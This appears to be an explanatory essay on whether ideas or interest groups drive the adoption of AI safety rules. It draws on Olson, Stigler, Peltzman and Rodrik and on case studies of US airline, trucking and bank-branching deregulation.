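# Do ideas or interests drive the adoption of AI safety rules?

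## The two accounts and how to test them

AI safety rules are requirements that governments, or companies themselves, place on the building and use of artificial intelligence to lower the chance of serious harm. Some have spread from one state or company to another, while others have failed in legislatures or lost much of their content along the way. Political scientists and economists explain these differences in two main ways. On the interest-group account, rules depend on what the affected groups stand to gain or lose materially and how well they can organise. On the ideational account, rules depend on beliefs about what is at stake, how the world works and which policies are possible. Someone who accepts the first account will look for organised allies and ways to buy off opponents, while someone who accepts the second will fund research, argument and the education of officials.

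A safety rule can be a law, such as the statutes in California, New York and Illinois that bind frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. It can also be a company's own commitment, usually a published safety framework that states which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Codes of practice fall between the two, since officials or outside experts draft them and companies decide whether to sign.

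A rule spreads when more governments or companies adopt it and keep its content. It stalls when opponents block or delay it, or when a higher government's law overrides it (preemption). It is captured when it passes in a form that serves the firms it was supposed to restrain.

### Stakes and organisation

The interest-group account starts from *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), in which the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups often beat large ones in a democracy, because people who share an interest do not automatically act on it. Each member of a large group gets the benefit of a victory whether or not they helped to win it, and no single contribution changes the result. Rational members therefore hold back, even when all of them agree on the goal. Large groups organise only if something forces members to contribute or if the organisation also sells them a private benefit,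 as the American Medical Association did with its journals and help in malpractice suits.

Suppose a safety rule would cost ten AI companies $10 million each and would be worth $20 to each of ten million people. The companies would lose $100 million and the public would gain $200 million, for a net benefit of $100 million. Suppose every $1 million of lobbying also changes the rule's chances by 15 percentage points. A company that spends $1 million against the rule saves an expected $1.5 million, so it pays to lobby even if the other nine do nothing. A citizen who spends $20 supporting the rule raises its chances by 0.0003 percentage points, for an expected return of about 0.006 cents. If all ten million citizens gave 20 cents, they would raise $2 million, increase the rule's chances by 30 points, and gain an expected $6 each, but no citizen has a financial reason to give the first 20 cents.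 Economists call the companies' stakes concentrated and the public's diffuse.

Olson's evidence was a congressional index of lobbying reports from the late 1940s, in which 825 of 1,247 organisations represented business. Olson traced this to the small number of firms in most industries. A count of lobbies is weak proof of influence, though, and Olson did not claim that business always wins. The National Association of Manufacturers and the Chamber of Commerce, which speak for business in general, have the same problems as other large groups, and they failed to stop progressive taxation and social-welfare laws. A single industry does best on a question that only it cares about, because it faces other organised forces when a question divides the whole country. Olson also set aside philanthropic and religious organisations, for which the theory is "not particularly useful". That leaves a gap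 here, because charities and donors with no financial stake do much of the campaigning for AI safety.

George Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, applied this logic to government and concluded that, "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". Unlike a firm, the state can coerce, and an industry can use that power to get cash, keep out new competitors, weaken products that compete with its own, or fix prices. Stigler expected industries to prefer keeping out competitors to receiving cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who want a share of it. Politicians need votes and money, and a compact industry can deliver both, while most voters never learn what a given rule costs them. According to an essay in ProMarket (2021), Stigler took from Olson the idea that producers, as the more compact group, solve the problem of acting together.

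Stigler tested this on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits, especially where their hauls were short and trucks could compete with them. Farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. Stigler found that limits were indeed looser in states with more farm trucks and longer rail hauls, and also in states with better roads. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks, where the effect of road quality was too weak to distinguish from chance. Stigler also studied when states began to license eleven occupations, but the results were weaker. Every statistically significant coefficient had the expected sign, but more than half of the coefficients were not significant, and Stigler conceded that the results were not robust.

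What Stigler described is now called regulatory capture, in which a rule or regulator comes to serve the regulated firms instead of the public it was meant to protect. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase does not occur in Stigler's article. Another ProMarket essay, written for the article's fiftieth anniversary, lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses and gives the famous sentence as the prime example. Stigler did allow for onerous rules, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, but called them exceptional. He thought it pointless to preach to the railway commissioners about their favours to railways, because only a change in their political support would change what they did.

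The economist Sam Peltzman gave the theory a less one-sided form in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). Peltzman's politician sets a regulated price to win as much support as possible. A higher price raises profits, which gains support from producers but loses it among consumers. The politician raises the price until a further rise would lose as much support as it gains. That price is normally between the competitive price and the monopoly price, so neither group gets everything it wants, and the price changes when either side's stakes change. In the example of the ten companies, such a legislator might pass a weaker rule that costs each company $3 million and is worth $12 to each citizen. The public would be better off than with no rule, though the companies would still prefer none.

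The political scientist James Q. Wilson doubted that capture was the normal case. In the late 1970s, he sent students into government agencies to check capture theory against what regulators did, according to Contemporary Thinkers' page on the 1980 book *The Politics of Regulation*. The resulting scheme sorts policies by whether few or many people bear the costs and whether few or many benefit. The examples below come from Stanford GSB's course material *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001).

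| Costs fall on | Benefits go to | Wilson's name | Example | Usual course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few | A few | Interest-group politics | Telecommunications | Both sides organise and bargain |
| A few | Many | Entrepreneurial politics | Closing a tax loophole | Opponents organise; someone must rouse the public |
| Many | A few | Client politics | River and harbour works | Beneficiaries lobby and the rest hardly notice |
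| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | Increases in welfare | Few groups form on either side |

The rule in the worked example belongs to entrepreneurial politics, so it can pass if a politician or campaigner invests time and reputation on behalf of people who have not organised. Wilson's scheme therefore leaves room for persuasion within a theory of interests, but its categories are less firm than the table suggests. Cameron's *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a teaching text on political analysis, sorts by whether each side has organised rather than by costs and benefits, because politics itself decides where the costs fall. A drafter can move a rule from one row to another by exempting small companies or paying for enforcement out of general taxes. Cameron adds that politicians sometimes serve an unorganised public because they expect voters to become angry later. A rule that passes without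 a lobby behind it can therefore still be the result of political calculation.

Interests and principles can also favor the same rule. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle recalled that when he reviewed federal regulations in the 1970s, industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared that reviewers would eliminate them. The title refers to laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support them on principle, and bootleggers support them because they sell more when legal sellers are shut. A bootleggers-and-Baptists coalition is any alliance in which one side wants a rule on moral grounds and the other profits from it. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper that applies the theory to its author's own years in government, finds such coalitions everywhere, but also finds that the winning moral argument changes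 from one administration to the next. The profit motive seems to stay constant there, while the moral ideas current at the time determine which profitable rules are considered.

### Beliefs and the list of options

The economist Dani Rodrik (2014) begins *When Ideas Trump Interests* by observing that hardly anyone defends a policy in public by saying it is good for their own firm. People appeal to fairness or the public interest instead. These appeals must persuade somebody, because there would be no point in making them if everyone saw them as only a cover.

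Rodrik does not reject the economist's picture of people who pursue their goals rationally. The argument is that the picture already has ideas hidden inside it. Take a veto player, meaning someone whose consent a reform needs, who must judge a policy that may turn out well or badly. The value of the policy to that player is

v = π · u(good) + (1 − π) · u(bad),

where π is the probability of the good outcome under that policy and u is how much the player cares about each outcome. The player compares v across the available policies and blocks anything worse than the present state of affairs. Ideas enter at three places. They shape u, because people must have some notion of who they are before they can know what they want. They shape π, because it rests on a model of how the economy and politics work. And they fix the list of available policies, because nobody can choose an option that nobody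 has thought of.

Each of the three can be put in dollars for the ten companies, with the cost of complying with the rule fixed at $10 million per company. First, the managers of one company might come to see themselves as partly responsible for the public and value each dollar of public benefit at six cents. The public's $200 million benefit would then be worth $12 million to them, more than the rule costs the company. Second, their values might stay the same, but they might come to believe that the company runs a 2 percent risk of an accident that would cost it $1 billion, and that the rule would halve the risk. The rule would then save the company an expected $10 million, and they would have no reason to oppose it. Third, someone might propose charging each citizen $11 and giving the money to the companies, which would leave each company $1 million ahead and each citizen $9 ahead.

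The last version raises the question of why such deals do not happen all the time. Rodrik plots the income of a ruling elite against that of ordinary citizens. An outer curve marks the most that the economy could yield. Countries are often far inside it, at a point where a better policy could make both groups richer. If the elite has the power to choose, its tolerance of so much waste looks irrational. The standard answer is that richer citizens may later throw the elite out of power, and a promise to compensate it loses force once it has given up its veto. Rodrik draws this as a second curve, well inside the first. The elite's income rises along it at first, because an elite that lives off the economy gains when citizens prosper, and falls once their prosperity begins to threaten its position. The elite chooses the top of this inner curve, which is the inefficient point.

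The position of the inner curve depends on which strategies the elite can think of, so a new political idea can push it outward, much as an invention expands what an economy can produce. Rodrik's best illustration is Chinese farm reform. Abolishing compulsory grain deliveries would have deprived the state of its revenue and urban workers of their cheap food. Instead, from the late 1970s the government kept the deliveries at the official price and let farmers sell any surplus at market prices. Peasants gained without the state or urban workers losing what they had. Planners took the idea from illegal rural markets that already worked this way.

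A follower of Stigler could accept every detail and still conclude that the reform went through because it benefited the powerful. Rodrik replies that the powerful would have gained just as much from it years earlier, yet had refused to consider it. His reply is somewhat convincing, but the Chinese leadership changed its mind only after Mao's death, which changed who ruled as well as what the rulers thought.

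Social constructivists, who hold that people learn their goals from shared norms and beliefs, say that interests are a kind of idea. Taken literally, this settles the dispute by definition, because any evidence for interests becomes evidence for ideas. A more useful version separates two meanings of "interest". Stakes are what a competent accountant could have worked out at the time, such as compliance costs or market shares. Beliefs are what the people involved thought they stood to gain or lose. The two often match, but when they differ, researchers can see which one a lobby or legislator acted on.

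Ideas and interests also influence each other. In *The Political Economy of Ideas*, Rodrik and Mukand (2018) model political entrepreneurs who look for stories that shift people's beliefs about how policies work or which group they belong to. The two kinds of story can reinforce each other, so a society more divided over identity may also change its view of economics. Interests help spread ideas that suit them, as banks did when they presented financial deregulation as good for ordinary households. Rodrik and Mukand add that an idea can later harm the interests that helped spread it. Similarly, an AI company that warns the public about catastrophic risk to look responsible or attract investors may help create demand for a rule it dislikes.

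Three more concepts describe how beliefs reach officials. In cultural capture, regulators come to share the industry's view of the world without bribes or pressure, perhaps because they trained with its staff and respect the same people. An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about causes and advise governments on them. A policy window is a short period, often after a shock, when a prepared proposal can pass that previously could not. The shock may not change the proposal's merits, but it makes politicians willing to consider it and favours proposals that are already drafted.

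### Four tests

Either account can explain almost anything after the fact. Rodrik complains that when a reform succeeds despite powerful opponents, interest-group theorists conclude that the opponents cannot have been so powerful, or that the reform did not hurt them. The ideational account has the same weakness, because someone once argued for every law and it is easy to credit the argument. Four questions can be used to get definite predictions from each account.

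| Test | Question | Evidence against the interest-group account | Evidence against the ideational account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Did stakes or beliefs move first? | Positions shift while costs and profits stay the same | An old argument has no effect until costs or profits shift |
| Losers | Did an organised group lose? | An organised group bears a net loss that no organised rival sought | Every organised group comes out whole |
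| Variation | Does the mix of interests predict who adopts the rule and when? | Places with similar industries adopt different rules | Industry mix predicts adoption, and exposure to the argument adds nothing |
| Fine print | Whom does the text serve? | Costly duties survive with no favour in return | Advocates' clauses fall out and the industry's stay |

Timing is the hardest test to use, though it looks the simplest. Interest-group theorists also expect change. Yandle named new technology, population shifts and unexpected prices as things that alter the demand for regulation, and all of these can be dated from company accounts or official statistics. But his list also includes new information, and voters who learn from it that a rule costs them more than it brings have changed their beliefs. Policy windows create the opposite difficulty, because an argument may be decades old and still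 have decided what passed when the shock came. Dates are therefore most useful when they show who changed position and what that person had just learned or lost.

To know whether an organised group lost, researchers have to check how it fared financially after the vote. Rodrik notes that elites often end up better off under reforms they had fought, so loud opposition does not prove a loss. A group may also lose to a rival lobby, which is ordinary interest-group politics. The best evidence for the ideas account would be a case in which diffuse interests defeated concentrated ones, the losers received no compensation, and no rival industry was on the winning side.

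Stigler's truck study is the model for the test of variation, but it also shows the method's limits. Its finding that states with better roads allowed heavier trucks could mean that legislators cared about damage to the public highways. It could also mean that states with much to gain from trucking chose to do both, and Stigler acknowledged that the causation might run either way. Any correlation between industry mix and rules has to be checked for alternative explanations like these. So does the claim that neighbouring states adopted a rule because its arguments spread, since neighbours also tend to share industries.

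A rule that favours large firms was not necessarily written by them. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports that Peltzman later took a milder view than Stigler, holding that a rule can improve health or safety and still help large firms, which carry the fixed costs of compliance more easily. The examples are drug approval and the American banking reforms of 2010, after which many small banks closed. Exemptions for small firms may reflect political influence rather than concern for the public. Stigler observed that small firms have more weight in politics than in the market, and pointed to the oil import quotas of 1959, which allowed the smallest refineries to import 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 percent. The most useful evidence is the drafting history, which can show who asked for a clause and what they gave up to get it.

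A rule backed by a bootleggers-and-Baptists coalition can meet all four tests for both accounts. The campaigners' belief and the firms' profit rise together, no organised group that matters loses, the rule appears wherever both partners are present, and the text contains something for each. To separate the accounts, researchers can look at places where one partner was missing. Profit was not necessary if the rule is adopted where campaigners are active but no firm stands to gain, and the moral argument was not necessary if it is adopted where firms stand to gain but nobody campaigns.

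## Airline and trucking deregulation in the United States, 1975–1980

Between 1975 and 1980 the US government gave up nearly all of its control over airline fares and routes and much of its control over trucking. Most airlines, the trucking companies and the unions in both industries wanted to keep the old rules, while most of those who stood to gain were scattered customers. These reforms are therefore the strongest historical evidence for the view that ideas drive policy.

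### What the regulators controlled

Under a 1938 law, the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) decided which airlines could fly between states, which routes each could serve and what fares they could charge. *What Makes Reform Happen?* (Noll and Owen, 1983) reports that by the early 1970s the board refused even to process applications from new companies. Because airlines could not compete on price, they competed on comfort, so the board also wrote rules on the size of a coach seat and the amount of meat in a sandwich. According to a Hoover Institution essay, J. Michael Roach, a CAB lawyer, had to write the reasons for awarding a route after being told only which airline had won. Roach made the reasons up, and the board did not change a word.

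Congress put interstate trucking under the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) in 1935, partly because the railways were losing freight to trucks and lobbied for it. Moore's *Trucking Deregulation* describes how the system worked. A new trucker needed an ICC certificate and could hardly ever get one if an existing carrier objected. Truckers had to file their rates thirty days in advance, and if competitors protested, the ICC normally suspended the new rate. From 1948 truckers could also set rates jointly without breaking antitrust law. The practical way to enter a market was to buy another carrier's operating rights, which by the 1970s sold for hundreds of thousands of dollars. A company that owned the rights from Cleveland to Buffalo and bought those from Buffalo to Pittsburgh had to send freight from Cleveland to Pittsburgh through Buffalo.

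Unionised truck drivers gained the most from regulation. Moore estimates that they earned about 50 percent more than comparable workers elsewhere, and the estimates in Peltzman (1989), *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation*, exceed 30 percent and rise over time. Airlines and their employees gained about 10 percent of revenue until the late 1960s, and less after that. Customers paid for these gains. The ICC controlled the trucking of cooked poultry but not fresh poultry, and the regulated rate was nearly 50 percent higher.

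Interest-group theorists had good reason to expect regulation to last, since each carrier and driver had much more at stake than any one customer. Noll and Owen add that the firms a rule protects will fight to keep it. On a pure interest-group model, reform is therefore least likely where policy has moved furthest from the public interest. President John Kennedy sent Congress a bill to reduce transport regulation in 1962, and it died in committee in both houses.

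### From the journals to the statute book

Criticism of the regulations was decades old by 1975. James Nelson had begun attacking trucking regulation in 1935, the year it started, and Lucile Keyes argued in 1949 that the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) should not keep new airlines out. In 1962 Richard Caves showed that air travel was not a natural monopoly, an industry that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. The most useful evidence came from Michael Levine, a law professor who in 1965 compared flights inside California, which were outside the CAB's authority, with interstate flights of similar length. The California fares were about half as high. In 1974 George Douglas and James Miller explained that the protected airlines were not especially profitable because they spent the extra revenue on frequent flights with many empty seats.

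According to Altshuler in *The politics of deregulation*, these arguments had no constituency while the economy boomed and prices were stable. The oil crisis of 1973 made inflation the main domestic problem, and price controls and tight money both had serious side effects. Economists agreed that deregulation would lower inflation, though only slightly, and do no harm.

In 1974 Senator Edward Kennedy, who was about to chair a minor subcommittee, hired Stephen Breyer, a Harvard law professor and later a Supreme Court justice, to run its staff. Breyer offered him a choice between working on airline regulation and on procedural reforms inspired by Watergate, and Kennedy chose airlines. Among the witnesses at the hearings of 1974 and 1975, only the airlines and the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) defended the existing regulation.

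The regulators then began to change course. Roy Pulsifer, a CAB official who had read the economists and found them convincing, led an internal study group that included Keyes. In July 1975 the group recommended ending controls on entry, exit and fares within three to five years. John Robson, the board's chairman from 1975 to 1977, later recalled having few views on airline policy at first. He took up the issue because it was already under discussion and the government had no money for new programmes. Alfred Kahn, the economist whom President Carter appointed as chairman in 1977, at first wanted only more efficient regulation. Kahn (1986), in *The Theory and Application of Regulation*, recalls that he planned to move gradually but found after some months that partial deregulation created more problems than it solved. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 ended federal control of entry and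 fares by 1983 and abolished the CAB by 1985.

In trucking, too, regulators loosened the rules before Congress voted. President Ford asked for legislation in November 1975 and appointed commissioners who favoured competition to the Interstate Commerce Commission, and Carter appointed more. The Motor Carrier Act of 1980 made operating certificates much easier to get, removed most limits on goods and routes, and let truckers raise or lower their rates by 15 percent without challenge. Moore thinks Congress acted mainly because the commissioners were going to deregulate anyway, and a statute could at least limit how far they went.

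### A stock of ideas, and its limits

In *The Politics of Deregulation*, Derthick and Quirk (1985) studied airlines, trucking and telecommunications, and doubted that economic events could explain deregulation. Because ideas mature slowly, they argued, officeholders who face an urgent problem choose from whatever advice already exists. By the mid-1970s that advice was nearly unanimous in favour of deregulation. Inflation opened a policy window for it, and it appealed both to conservatives who disliked government and to consumer advocates who disliked business privilege. *Remembering Martha Derthick & The Politics of Ideas*, a tribute in the Yale Journal on Regulation, quotes Derthick and Quirk's surprise that "some of the most politically potent of American industries" fought hard, with organised labour beside them, and lost.

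The industries' defence of regulation was also weaker than it looked. United, the largest airline, endorsed deregulation in 1975, after the Civil Aeronautics Board had given it almost no new routes for eight years. The pilots' union had no full-time lobbyist.

Derthick and Quirk also examine areas where reform failed or stalled, including natural gas pricing, milk marketing and the maritime industry. Natural gas is the easiest to reconcile with their argument, because agreement among economists was not enough when the public expected to pay for the reform. Federal controls held the price of "old" gas below the market level, so ending them risked raising bills, and a politician worried about inflation had reason to keep them. Edward Kennedy, who wanted more competition in both air travel and milk, opposed deregulating natural gas, according to Reason's *The Curious Politics of Deregulation*.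 Congress loosened the controls on new gas in 1978 and kept those on old gas.

Milk and shipping are harder to explain, because competition was expected to lower prices there too. *The Monopoly Makers*, a 1973 book by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader's study group, attacked the CAB and the shipping cartel in separate chapters. Congress abolished the CAB and later strengthened the cartel. Altshuler suggests that airlines were an easy target because they were a small industry and passengers could see the fares. But shoppers cannot see what trucking adds to the price of a chicken, so visibility does not explain the 1980 trucking reform. By then the ICC was already dismantling its own system, so Congress could no longer preserve it by doing nothing.

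### Three replies

In *Economic Rents as a Barrier to Deregulation* (1986), the economist Crandall argues that Congress deregulated industries where owners' rents, meaning income above what a competitive market would pay, were small, and did nothing where they were large, as in television broadcasting. Airline owners had almost no rents left to lose, and truck owners stood to lose perhaps $400 million. But unions also stood to lose, and this was foreseeable, since the ICC predicted before the vote that deregulation would cut truckers' wages by 21 percent in five years. Crandall replies that unions were in decline, with their share of the private workforce falling since 1954, and had little political influence to use, especially on behalf of the Teamsters, the drivers' union. The decline is well documented, but the reply comes close to the habit Rodrik complains of, concluding that any group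 that lost must have been weak.

Peltzman's 1989 review deals with the same problem more systematically. Once competition or inefficiency uses up the gains from regulation, the politicians in Peltzman's 1976 model have little left to share out, and the coalition behind the rules breaks up. This explanation fits railways well. They lost traffic to trucks, had a series of bankruptcies in the early 1970s and then asked for deregulation. Peltzman counts airlines as a success for the theory too. Jets made more nonstop routes possible, the CAB let more carriers compete on long routes, and the average share of seats filled fell from 63 percent in the 1950s to 48 percent in the early 1970s. Peltzman admits that trucking does not fit, because the drivers' wage premium was still growing when Congress acted. Trucking companies were doing less well, but Peltzman does not think that is enough for the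 theory to explain trucking deregulation.

I would expect the airlines to have asked for deregulation, as the railways did, if regulation had become worthless to them.

Most airlines fought deregulation. Baily (1989) reports in *Summary of the Papers* that Levine and Noll told Peltzman the airlines' payoff from regulation had been rising, not falling. Levine was not neutral, since he had joined the CAB's staff under Kahn to carry out the reform. But Levine (1981) also points out in *Revisionism Revised?* that nobody knew in advance which carriers would do well without controls. An airline that earned little under regulation could still reasonably fear deregulation, so its position depended on its beliefs as well as its profits.

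In *What caused airline deregulation*, the economist McDonnell combines the two accounts. Around 1970, recession, fuel costs and half-empty planes pushed airline returns below those in manufacturing, while unregulated carriers flying within single states earned more and charged less. The CAB responded by protecting the airlines more openly, which angered a public that already distrusted government. Legislators usually leave an agency alone while their constituents are content, and investigate when it becomes an embarrassment. McDonnell's account explains well why Congress looked at the CAB in 1974, but less well why Congress adopted the economists' remedy and abolished the board, when it could have responded to a failing agency with higher fares or stricter supervision.

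In *The Ideological Origins of Deregulation* (The Regulatory Review, 2019), the law professor Reuel Schiller gives a third reply. He argues that ideas mattered, but that most Americans learned to distrust regulators from the left rather than from free-market economists. Nader's colleagues testified for deregulation, and Charles Reich's attack on bureaucracy, *The Greening of America*, topped the bestseller list for 20 weeks in 1970. The notes to Schiller's *The Curious Origins of Airline Deregulation* (2020) show that Kahn's textbook cited Nader, Reich and the radical historian Gabriel Kolko. This helps explain why a liberal senator led the campaign. But general hostility to the state cannot fully explain deregulation, because Congress also passed major laws on clean air, workplace safety and toxic substances in the same decade.

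### The four tests

Ideas better explain who lost in trucking and the details of the law in airlines. Interests better explain the variation, and the evidence on timing supports a combination of the two.

The arguments for deregulation had little effect for decades, which counts against a simple account in which ideas drove the change. But inflation changed what presidents and senators needed without reducing what drivers and truck owners earned from regulation. Most of the people who switched sides had learned something. Pulsifer learned from the economists, Kahn from running the Civil Aeronautics Board, and Senator Howard Cannon, whose committee handled aviation, from hearings he had begun as a neutral. United Airlines switched because it had lost out on routes.

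The Teamsters and the trucking companies clearly lost. The unionised share of the trucking workforce fell from around 60 percent in the late 1970s to 28 percent by 1985, and operating rights became almost worthless. Some organised business was on the winning side, since shippers supported the reform. However, Altshuler points out that the largest shippers could already avoid the rules by using private or contract trucks, and farm shippers had an exemption. The largest shippers therefore had the least reason to fight for the reform, though they had the most money. The airline result is less clear, because the companies' gains had shrunk and, by the mid-1980s, pilots were the only main employee group to have suffered a real fall in income.

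The variation in which industries were deregulated favours interests, because Congress mostly left large rents alone, even where the critics' arguments were just as good. Trucking is the main exception, but only at the federal level. A decade later, most states still strictly controlled prices and entry for trucking within their borders, although their officials had access to the same research. Bank branching is clearer evidence for interests, since the mix of interests in each state helps to predict when it reformed.

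The text of the 1978 Act gave the airlines little. It guaranteed service to small communities, but it replaced the hidden subsidy that other passengers had been paying with an explicit one paid by taxpayers. The trucking companies and the Teamsters did better in 1980, when they prevented full deregulation. The companies still had to file their rates with the ICC and could still agree on increases together, which antitrust law would have forbidden in almost any other industry.

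## Bank branching deregulation in the American states, 1970–1994

Each state set its own limits on bank branches, and the states lifted them at different times over two decades. Researchers can therefore check whether the mix of interests in a state predicts when it acted, which makes branching the clearest statistical test of whether interests or ideas drove deregulation. Congress deregulated airlines for the whole country at once, so researchers can compare that decision only with decisions about other industries.

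### Who gained from the limits

In 1970 only twelve states let banks open branches anywhere within their borders. Most of the others either limited a bank's branches to its own city or county or banned branches altogether, a system known as unit banking. No state admitted banks from other states. Kroszner and Strahan's *Regulation and Deregulation of the US Banking Industry* (2014) mentions that until the early 1990s Illinois could forbid a bank to open a branch within a certain number of feet of another bank's main office.

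Limits on bank branching began as a way for states to raise money. The Constitution stopped the states from issuing paper money and from taxing interstate commerce, so they sold bank charters, taxed banks and bought bank shares. In the early nineteenth century a dozen states got more than 10 percent of their revenue from banks, and Massachusetts and Delaware got most of theirs from them. A state could share in the profits of a local monopoly, but banks chartered elsewhere paid it no fees. Federal law later reinforced the states' power over branching. The McFadden Act of 1927 in effect bound nationally chartered banks to state branching rules, and a 1956 law barred bank holding companies, which own banks, from buying a bank in another state unless that state allowed it.

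Small banks kept defending the limits long after the states had stopped depending on the money, because the limits kept out larger, more efficient rivals. Borrowers bore much of the cost. When states lifted the limits, average loan rates fell, though deposit rates did not change. In 1980 the more profitable half of banks held slightly under 50 percent of bank assets in the unit-banking states, but about 70 percent in states that had long allowed branching. As in Stigler's theory, each small banker had a lot at stake, while each customer had little.

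A typical state first let a holding company own several banks, which it had to run separately. It then let the company merge them into branches of one bank, and finally let banks open new branches anywhere in the state. Kroszner and Strahan date each state's reform to when it allowed the mergers, because only that step had a consistent effect on bank costs and economic growth.

### The chance of deregulating each year

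Kroszner and Strahan, in *What Drives Deregulation?* (1999), followed the 39 states that still restricted branching in 1970. By 1992, when the data end, all of them except Arkansas, Iowa and Minnesota had allowed branching through mergers. The sample has 637 state-years, counting each state once for every year until it acted.

The method is a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a state deregulates in a given year if it has not done so already. In 1976, 37 of the 39 states still had limits and only New York lifted them, so the hazard rate was about 3 percent. In 1988, sixteen states still had limits and six lifted them, for a rate of 38 percent. Kroszner and Strahan used the Weibull form of the model:

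h(t, x) = p · t^(p−1) · exp(β · x)

Here t is the time since 1970, x lists the state's characteristics in that year, and β gives the weight of each. The number p sets how the chance changes with time alone. If p is above 1, the chance rises every year, even if nothing else about the state changes.

The same equation can be rearranged as ln T = β* · x plus an error term, where T is the waiting time and β* = −β/p. A positive β* therefore means delay. For small banks' share of a state's bank assets, β* is 6.48. A typical difference between observations (one standard deviation) is about 0.05, and multiplying the two gives roughly 0.3. Kroszner and Strahan read this as a wait 30 percent longer, which is a delay of about 4.7 years on the average wait of 15.8 years. Strictly, adding 0.3 to a logarithm raises the underlying number by 35 percent, so the delay is closer to five and a half years. Both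 figures assume that the state had the higher share throughout the period.

Kroszner and Strahan compared the private-interest theory, which Stigler and Peltzman developed, with the public-interest theory, under which governments regulate to correct market failures. If the public-interest theory is right, states should drop a harmful rule sooner where it does more harm.

| One-standard-deviation rise in | Effect on the wait | Private-interest prediction | Public-interest prediction |
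|---|---|---|---|
| Small banks' share of bank assets | 4.7 years longer | Longer | Shorter |
| Relative size of the insurance industry, where banks may sell insurance | 3.5 years longer | Longer | Shorter |
| Small banks' capital relative to large banks' | 2.4 years longer | Longer | Longer |
| Small firms' share of all firms | About 3 years shorter | Shorter | Shorter |
| Democrats' share of control of state government | About 2 years longer | None | None |

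The theories predict opposite results in the first two rows. States where small banks held more of the assets waited longer to deregulate, even though their branching limits protected more inefficient lenders and cost the public more. States with large insurance industries also waited longer, although their customers stood to gain more from competition. Insurers feared that banks with many branches would use them to sell insurance.

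The next two rows fit both theories. Financially weak small banks had fewer resources to oppose deregulation, but they were also more likely to fail at taxpayers' expense. Small firms borrow mainly from banks, so they had reason to lobby for competition among banks, and a government that cared only about the public would also have wanted to help them.

High loan rates and bank failures did not predict when a state deregulated. The loan-rate result counts against the public-interest theory, since expensive credit should have made reform more urgent. Small banks and insurers were right about what they stood to lose. After deregulation, small banks lost market share, and insurance shrank relative to banking in the states where banks could sell it.

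### Regions, neighbours and old laws

The insurance result is fragile. When Kroszner and Strahan added indicators for four regions of the country, the coefficient fell from 3.24 to 0.55, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect of Democratic control also fell, from 0.31 to 0.11, and was no longer statistically significant. The results for small banks and small firms remained. The evidence against the public-interest theory therefore comes mostly from the result for small banks.

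The link between a larger small-bank share and later deregulation comes from lasting differences between states. When Kroszner and Strahan compared each state only with itself over time, the small-bank share no longer had a significant effect, though small banks' capital and the size of the insurance industry still did. Strict branching laws help small banks survive, so a state with a long-standing distrust of big banks might have ended up with strict laws, many small banks and a late reform without much lobbying. Kroszner and Strahan partly dealt with this by adding an indicator for the sixteen unit-banking states, which lowered the small-bank coefficient only from 6.48 to 5.16 and left it highly significant.

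They also assumed that each state's timing was independent of the others'. Garrett, Wagner and Wheelock (2005), in *A spatial analysis of state banking regulation*, found that other states' choices had a large effect on a state's own branching and interstate rules. Arguments could have spread between legislatures, but competition for banking business could also explain the effect. Between 1984 and 1988, 38 states joined regional or national arrangements that let their banks buy one another, and a state might have changed its branching law to prepare for such purchases. Neighbouring states also tend to have similar banks, which could have led them to adopt similar rules.

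### Beliefs about local banks

Evidence against the public-interest theory is not necessarily evidence against the ideational account, because legislators can sincerely believe that a harmful rule helps the public. If people in states with many small banks thought that local banks served their towns better, those states would have deregulated later even without lobbying. The small-bank result fits this belief as well as it fits pressure from bankers.

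Kroszner and Strahan had almost no measure of beliefs. The closest was party control, and they warned that a politician's views may simply reflect constituents' economic interests. They did not measure how much legislators knew about the research on branching or what voters thought of large banks.

The belief in local banks was real, at least as rhetoric. *When Capture Fails* (Quincy and Xu, 2026) describes how rural newspapers and the journal *The Banker Farmer* presented the unit bank as a defence of local independence against Wall Street. The study covers 1920 to 1940, when many states changed their rules on opening banks. During the boom of the 1920s, states with larger rural populations were more likely to raise the minimum capital for new banks, which protected existing local banks. In the Depression, the same kinds of states made entry easier by allowing more branches.

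Illinois provides unusually direct evidence because voters had to approve its banking laws by referendum. Rural voters supported higher barriers in the 1920s and opposed them in the 1930s, especially in counties where banks had failed. Quincy and Xu argue that a town that owns its bank benefits from a local monopoly, but once the bank has closed, the town mainly wants somewhere to deposit money and borrow.

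This is good evidence for the interest-group account, since the old rhetoric did not keep rural voters loyal once their interests had changed. However, a bank failure also teaches people that small banks are risky, and we cannot tell from the votes whether people were responding to that lesson or to their losses. The choice of remedy also reflects beliefs. In earlier crises, legislators had restored access to banks by lowering capital requirements, but in the 1930s they mostly kept those requirements high and allowed branches instead. Quincy and Xu attribute this to voters having come to see that capital makes banks safer.

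### Why the 1970s

State branching laws had changed little between the Depression and 1970. Kroszner and Strahan attribute the deregulation that followed mainly to technology, which made the limits less valuable to small banks and more costly to large ones. Cash machines spread during the 1970s and weakened the tie between customers and the nearest bank. There were 18,500 by 1980 and more than 61,000 by 1985. Savers could also invest in money market funds by post or telephone, and these funds grew from nothing in 1970 to $242 billion in 1985. Computerised credit scoring then made a local banker's knowledge of borrowers less important, so large banks could lend to small firms more easily and had more reason to lobby for entry. Small banks' share of assets had already fallen from 24 percent in 1960 to 18 percent in 1970.

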